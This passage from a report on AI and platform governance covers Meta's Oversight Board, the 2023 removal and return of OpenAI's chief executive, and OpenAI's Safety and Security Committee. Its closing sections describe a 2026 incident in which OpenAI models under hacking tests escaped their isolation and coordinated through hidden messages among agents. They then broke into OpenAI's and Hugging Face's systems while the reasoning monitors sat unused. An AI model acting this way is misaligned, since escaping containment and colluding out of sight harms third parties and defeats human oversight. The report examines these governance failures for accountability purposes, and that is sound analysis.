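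The board called those rules incoherent. Its binding ruling changed nothing about the video, but it also made optional recommendations. It advised Meta to extend the rules to audio as well as video, actions as well as words, and fakes made without AI, and to label most altered media instead of removing it. In April, Meta responded by announcing that it would label a wider range of AI-made video, audio and images, and would stop removing media just for being manipulated.

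According to the Oversight Board, Facebook users saw more than 360 million pieces of content with AI labels over 29 days in October 2024, and Instagram users saw 330 million. Users clicked to learn more on about 2% of those posts on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. These figures don't show whether the labels made anyone less likely to believe a fake. The Scottish video had no label because its uploader had not told Meta that AI had made it.

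### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules to let users, for example, call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as "household objects or property". Automated systems would stop looking for less serious violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

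Meta did not ask the board for an advisory opinion first, and the charter did not require it to. The board's public response that day was friendly, and it welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. By 23 April it was much more critical. It issued 17 recommendations and said Meta had made the changes "hastily" and had not disclosed whether it had assessed their effect on human rights.

The board also published its first rulings since the change, including two on posts about transgender people that Meta had left up. The board found that neither post broke the old or new rules, because neither directly attacked people for their gender identity, though a minority thought both would have broken the old rules, according to NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules*. The LGBTQ+ group GLAAD called the posts harassment, while a conservative women's group said they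 weren't hate speech and that people should be free to debate the subject.

Whichever side was right, the board was applying rules that Meta had just rewritten on its own. The board can criticise those rules on human rights grounds, but Meta can change the likely outcome of future cases by changing the rules.

Meta did consult the board before taking Community Notes abroad. In an opinion published in March 2026, the board advised Meta to exclude some countries or delay the rollout there, such as those with repressive governments, armed conflict or an approaching election. It also doubted that the notes could be Meta's main answer to false information. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that notes often appear late, few reach users, and they do not reduce a post's reach.

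### Who counts compliance

Meta says it has carried out every ruling, and the board says Meta has kept its promise to honour them. Both have an interest in saying so, but a refusal would be hard to hide because rulings are public and concern specific posts.

Obeying a ruling is also fairly easy. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. In other cases Meta reverses its decision before the board rules. In 2026, for example, it restored a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbian couples after the board selected the case, according to The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*.

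The figures for recommendations depend on who is counting and what counts as success.

- The board's five-year report puts the share that Meta has implemented at 75% of more than 300.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to explore.
- The Oversight Board's home page still had a third figure in August 2026: 60% of more than 250, "implemented or in progress". This is probably an older count.

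The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations by status. Adding up its categories gives 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two with no further updates. The list probably omits many recommendations that Meta had finished earlier, so it doesn't contradict the board's figure of 75%. The board's figure is the best of these because its staff make their own assessment, although the proof they ask for still comes from Meta.

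A company can also implement a recommendation without solving the problem. In 2023 the board asked Meta to create a framework for judging its work during elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so, and the board reported the recommendation as implemented but noted that it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, on a weekend of nationwide demonstrations. In Brazil, technical restrictions affected President Lula da Silva's accounts shortly before an election runoff.

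The board said on 20 October that it had found "recurrent enforcement failures", according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Meta apologised for the No Kings removals, which it blamed on automated systems, and denied favouring either Brazilian candidate. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that the board thought cross-check would probably have prevented the American error if Meta had included the activists in it. The framework may have prevented other mistakes, but counting it as implemented does not show whether it did.

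### Money and cases in late 2026

Meta promised another $150 million in 2022, and the board said in its five-year report that it had enough money until 2027. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned more cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. The newsletter's unnamed sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and that the staff expected layoffs.

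In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had funded the board through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases, and he thanked the company for its leadership. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the new funding was $13 million, citing Reuters. As its designers intended, the trust prevents Meta from punishing a ruling by withdrawing money it has already paid. But Meta can make the next payment much smaller, and the board knows this when it writes each ruling.

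The board was still deciding cases in 2026. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a ruling on an AI-generated sexualised video as case 2026-021, which suggests that the board had numbered at least 21 cases that year. It had begun to review account bans as well as posts. In June it upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted visual threats against a female journalist, according to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures*.

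### What the remit leaves out

Defenders of the board point to the rulings Meta has obeyed and the policies it has changed. Some of those policy changes affected far more people than any ruling could. Meta had been removing Iranian protesters' posts that used a slogan against the country's supreme leader, because it read the slogan as a death threat. After the board persuaded Meta to allow the slogan during the protests, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% on the pages and accounts the board compared. Meta also relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word that often means "martyr" and had led to more removals than any other single word. Widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. Other events may have contributed to both increases, but users could clearly say things that Meta had previously deleted.

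Critics argue that the board mostly deals with individual posts, while much of the harm comes from how Meta ranks posts, sells advertising and designs its products. They are right about the board's binding powers. The charter lets the board decide what happens to a post and gives it no powers beyond those listed, so it cannot order Meta to change its ranking algorithm or ad targeting.

However, the board can comment on these matters when a case raises them. In 2026 it ruled on two videos about sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil. Meta had restored them with warning screens but had stopped its systems from recommending them. The board asked Meta to treat warnings and recommendations separately, so that posts raising awareness could reach people, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*. Cross-check was also a matter of system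 design, so the board does have some influence in this area, but it can only make recommendations.

The same limit applies to Meta's AI products. The board can review a fake video once somebody posts it on Facebook, but the charter gives it no power over what Meta's chatbot tells a user in private, what its image generator will draw, or whether the company releases a model. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved those standards. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. An independent board might have caught this earlier, but Meta had no obligation to show the standards to the Oversight Board.

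The board has started to study AI models anyway. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), its first evaluation of language models, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. None of the five companies has to respond to this research.

No other company has joined the board. The trust's stated purpose covers "one or more online platforms", so the trustees could in principle fund similar work elsewhere, and Platformer reported that a new body for other technology companies was one option under discussion. But the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the charter or move the money to another trust. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a report by the technology site Engadget that the board had wanted to work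 with AI companies but Meta had not moved the idea forward.

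## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta about a post but, unlike OpenAI's directors, has no say in who runs the company.

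### A company designed to resist its investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI said in early tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, that it would develop AI to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, which campaigns for the nonprofit to keep its power, argues that the founders thought a commercial developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would harm the public.

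In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. (In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, which also warn about a few companies controlling very powerful AI. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes them as a replacement for the Charter.)

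The founders had already argued about who would hold that power. In early 2018, Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million, proposed that he take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merge OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

OpenAI soon needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than it expected to raise as a charity. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could make money up to a limit. Anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in.

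An investor who put in $10 million could keep at most $1 billion, the same figure TechCrunch gave when it explained the scheme. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If the share came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and until then an investor had the same reason to protect the investment as in any other company.

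OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, according to a short post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of 8 times the investment, the same $10 million could have earned at most $80 million. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2019) what cap it had agreed with Microsoft, its largest backer.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. OpenAI (2019) explained that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. This design did not require employees to stay if they disliked a decision, or investors to provide more money.

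### Six directors and four votes

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Removing Altman required four votes. He and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so the other four all had to agree.

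Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been considering dismissing Sam Altman for at least a year. In a sworn interview before the Musk trial, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and, at one point, supported asking her to leave. If she had left, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote for a majority on the five-member board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Altman could then have appointed friendly replacements and kept control of the board permanently. Nobody has proved that Altman planned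 this, but the directors' narrow majority helps explain why they acted quickly and in secret.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

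### From Friday to Tuesday

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023), and three senior researchers were reportedly leaving too (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

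On Saturday 18 November, investors and executives pressed the board to reconsider. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it could be consistent. That weekend the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

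On Sunday 19 November, Altman negotiated over his return, but the board stood by its decision and said in a statement that his lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company. Murati, the interim chief executive, refused to sign the statement. She texted Altman that things were going "directionally very bad" for him. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, but the staff still had no detailed explanation.

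On Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Microsoft was also willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. That morning, about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

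The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, the sale would not go through, and many employees would lose a life-changing sum.

Late on the evening of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive but not as a director. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board. Altman accepted an independent investigation into the events. Microsoft soon received a non-voting seat on the board.

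### The law firm's review and the directors' accounts

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but no full report.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not warned important stakeholders or let Altman respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the review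 ended.

This is useful evidence, though outsiders can't compare the summary with the interviews, and the two directors who commissioned the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The findings don't entirely vindicate either side, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to.

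Toner agreed that the dismissal was about trust. In an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, she also said that an OpenAI lawyer warned her during the crisis that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign and the company collapsed. The warning overstated the law, since a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose. But needlessly destroying the charity's most valuable asset could still breach that duty, so she could not ignore the legal risk.

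In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner gave some examples of why the board had stopped trusting Altman. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman could always explain any single incident, she said, but all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe" what he told them. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) reports that Taylor disputed her claims. OpenAI has described Altman's ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement that brought him no financial benefit.

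Her last example makes the review's distinction between trust and safety less reassuring. A board that believes the chief executive has misled it about safety procedures may have no complaint about a particular product because it doesn't know enough to make one. Such a board has the same problem as the hypothetical veto board that could block a release but saw only management's summary.

### What came out at the trial

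Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission for money. By then he owned a competing company, xAI, and OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. The three-week trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

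Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty, although it was not one of Musk's claims. In recorded testimony, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that McCauley also said she had been concerned about Altman's truthfulness. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

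Murati's evidence supported the board on one important point. She had worried about Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times: *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). In September 2022, she had complained to him in writing that constant changes of priority were causing chaos. But she described her concerns as entirely about management, and she had publicly supported his return.

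One accusation did involve safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, shared with Microsoft, that reviewed models before release. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need this review. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about this. If true, the directors needed to know, because their chief executive would have misrepresented legal advice to get around a safety check.

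Sutskever had not asked Kwon. In his deposition he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. The memo also claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked with that executive. He said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo, and he did not remember discussing this with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

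#### The verdict

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Field (2026) explains that the remaining claim failed along with one of these two.

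For the charitable trust claim, the cut-off was August 2021. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, while OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, saying that there was substantial evidence for it and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot", DW reported. Musk promised to appeal. (An appeal that xAI had filed by that summer concerned a separate case about trade secrets.)

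The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also did not need to decide whether the old board had been right to dismiss Altman, so the trial contributed to that question mainly through its testimony.

### Why the dismissal did not last

Many people concluded that legal control is worth little if employees and investors can leave, and the events fit that conclusion well. Nobody showed that the vote was invalid, and WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the discretion to hold it. But almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer meant they could move together and have the computers they needed, which was much less risky than resigning alone. The risk of losing the share sale gave them another reason to want Altman back. Toner and McCauley themselves wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably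 withstand the pressure of profit.

The signatures don't prove that the staff trusted Altman, though. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared the company would otherwise fall apart and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever had accused Altman of habitual lying, but he signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he had decided that letting OpenAI collapse would not serve its mission.

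There is also a good case that this board threw away its chances. It asked about 770 people to accept the sudden removal of a popular leader with one vague sentence of explanation. It named Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision. She had supplied much of the evidence, so she was the one person who could have told the staff that the concerns did not come only from outsiders on the board. Toner said at the trial that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had wanted the board to establish the decision's legitimacy before she would serve. The employees' letter specifically attacked the board's process.

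The directors had reasons for saying so little. A fuller explanation might have exposed Murati and Sutskever as their sources and led to lawsuits, and much of the memo would not have survived close questioning. But these were also reasons to prepare more thoroughly. The four directors could have quietly hired a law firm and checked the most serious claims with the people involved. They would have risked Altman finding out and trying to change the board. Still, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year, and the directors had at least enough time to write a statement with one solid example.

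Better communication alone might not have saved the board's decision. Brockman and the three researchers were leaving on the first day, before any explanation could have had much effect on the rest of the staff. Altman has also kept his job since the former directors published their examples and the witnesses testified. That comparison is imperfect, because by then OpenAI had a board that supported him and he had spent years consolidating his position.

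Another view is that the structure worked. OpenAI had told its investors that the mission came first, and four directors removed its chief executive at great risk to the investors' money. Three of them held no stake in the company, and the fourth, Sutskever, put his own shares at risk. Even Toner's remark about letting the company be destroyed follows from this design. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, so the talks with Anthropic were less outlandish than they sounded.

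But if the directors had held out, most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft. Microsoft, already one of the world's richest companies, would then have employed OpenAI's researchers without a nonprofit overseeing them. That would have been very close to the concentration of power that the Charter was meant to prevent. Avoiding it is the best argument for the compromise, even if the board was right about Altman.

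The evidence for the board's case against Altman is stronger than it looked in November 2023. Two of his most senior colleagues and two independent directors testified to broadly similar problems, and a board can't supervise a chief executive whose word it can't rely on. The accounts are not fully independent, since Murati supplied so much of the material. Several specific accusations also remain unproven. The directors had reasonable grounds to lose confidence in Altman, but probably not to dismiss him that Friday without hearing from him first.

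Poor preparation best explains why the board lost nearly everyone's support at once, including that of two people who had helped build its case, and Microsoft's offer best explains why it could not recover. If the directors had had Murati's open support and a specific, verified account of Altman's conduct, they might have kept enough of the staff to make the offer less dangerous. They would still have needed money and computers from Microsoft, whose chief executive wanted Altman back.

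## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 but could not make the removal last. The next board set up a committee with the narrower job of reviewing safety and, if necessary, holding back an individual model. That committee now has firmer legal backing than most similar bodies, and incidents involving OpenAI's own models seriously tested it in 2026.

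### How the committee became independent

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, as it began training a new flagship model. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it with Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Altman was therefore helping to supervise his own decisions.

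That August, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined both the board and the committee. OpenAI still listed Altman as a committee member. In September, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures, the committee recommended making itself independent. Altman left it and Kolter became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. The committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. But its members were all OpenAI directors, and the board could presumably have voted to take this power back.

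The attorneys general of Delaware and California made that much harder. OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure for its investors and first proposed one in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. Under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

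Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In late October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a long list of commitments.

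### What the agreements require

The fullest published text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Delaware's list is nearly the same.

Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares called Class N. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or to alter its charter in ways that particularly hurt the holder of those shares. The foundation's board may one day give up the shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors, which would give him time to go to court.

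On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) law requires. If delaying a model by two months would make it safer but lose $5 billion in sales, another PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore them. They could still argue that the delay would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful competitor take the lead, and through such arguments much of the commercial pressure can still influence the decision.

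The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The contract covers how OpenAI develops its models as well as how it releases them.

The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other director also had to serve only on the foundation's board.

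OpenAI could not quietly abolish this committee the way Google abolished its outside council, because neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent, and either can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. However, OpenAI has published neither the contract that contains the approval right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The public agreement also doesn't define "safety and security" precisely. Resuming a risky test quickly is clearly a safety decision, but the company might describe giving its monitoring team fewer computers as ordinary budgeting.

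### The path of a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main set of safety rules, describes how a decision to release a model reaches the committee.

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, looks at what the model can do and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, accepts or rejects the recommendations and decides whether to release the model.
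3. The committee oversees that decision. Under the 2025 agreements it can ask for more safeguards or stop the release.

The framework uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

For example, the advisory group might recommend two safeguards for a model that is good at hacking, and Altman might approve the release with only one. The committee could then insist on the second, or hold the model back for a reason that neither he nor the group had thought of. But it would be acting at the end of the process, when the company has probably set a launch date and customers are waiting, and it would be relying largely on what the advisory group and the executives had told it. A model that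 OpenAI is only testing internally never reaches this stage, because there is no release to approve.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that in many other cases its requests for more information before its final review had also caused a delay. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript.

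This is more than Axon's board or Google's outside council could have done. An informal request for data may be the more useful of the two methods, because OpenAI's staff will learn to bring better evidence next time.

But Kolter's account leaves out most of what one would need to judge the committee. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what worried it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for short delays that caused little disruption. Kolter was speaking under oath, which makes it credible that the committee made the two requests, but he was also describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant.

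### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards, and the most capable was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. They got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

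About 1,200 AI agents, which should have been working separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted a weekend. OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report in August that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The table lists the main decisions before and after the attack, mostly from Not For Private Gain's chronology, and what is publicly known about the committee's part in each.

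| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| May | Staff noticed agents from separate tasks exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant, and the exchanges continued | None |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations, three days after agents had crashed an internal server | None |
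| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers | Oversees the review, according to OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, its next flagship model, and paused some of the work | None |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run | None |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted that run | None |

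The committee may have acted without leaving a public record, since board committees usually meet in private, and Kolter may have questioned the executives about all of this. But the only committee work that OpenAI has described publicly began after the damage. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its review had "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. Neither OpenAI nor the spokesperson explained what the oversight involved.

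The committee almost certainly did not know about the attack while it was happening, since OpenAI's management didn't either. If the committee never asked how OpenAI was supervising tests like this one, that is harder to excuse. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. In a post that August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its largest training runs and the models its staff were using. Reviewing that choice was part of the committee's job, which includes reviewing safety practices during development. Either management told the committee about the gap and the committee seems to have accepted it, or the committee lacked some of the most important information it needed.

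The committee had no release to halt, like the hypothetical veto board whose company was already using a dangerous model internally. It could have stopped the tests under its wider authority over development, but only if someone had told it in June or early July that something was wrong.

### The pauses and Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Over the following weeks it kept a significant amount of Astra and hacking-related work on hold until it could move it to more secure systems. It had also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

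On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. The company also restricted access to the most powerful hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that some customers' legitimate tasks would be interrupted as a result.

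OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, sets no specific safeguards for the Critical level because OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for rating Astra as Critical first and then improvising the protections. Those protections, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, may be good. But one reason to write rules in advance is that a company with a nearly finished product will be tempted to decide that whatever it has is enough. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would update the framework.

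The committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's, according to a TechCrunch report that Сизов (2026) translates in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. So unless OpenAI ignored its agreements, the committee must have allowed Astra's release, about six weeks after the company disclosed what had happened at Hugging Face. It may have had good reasons and may have insisted on some of the limits. But Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's handling of safety since then. The committee has not published its reasons for allowing the release of the first model that OpenAI considers a critical risk, although Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons even when it restores a single Facebook post.

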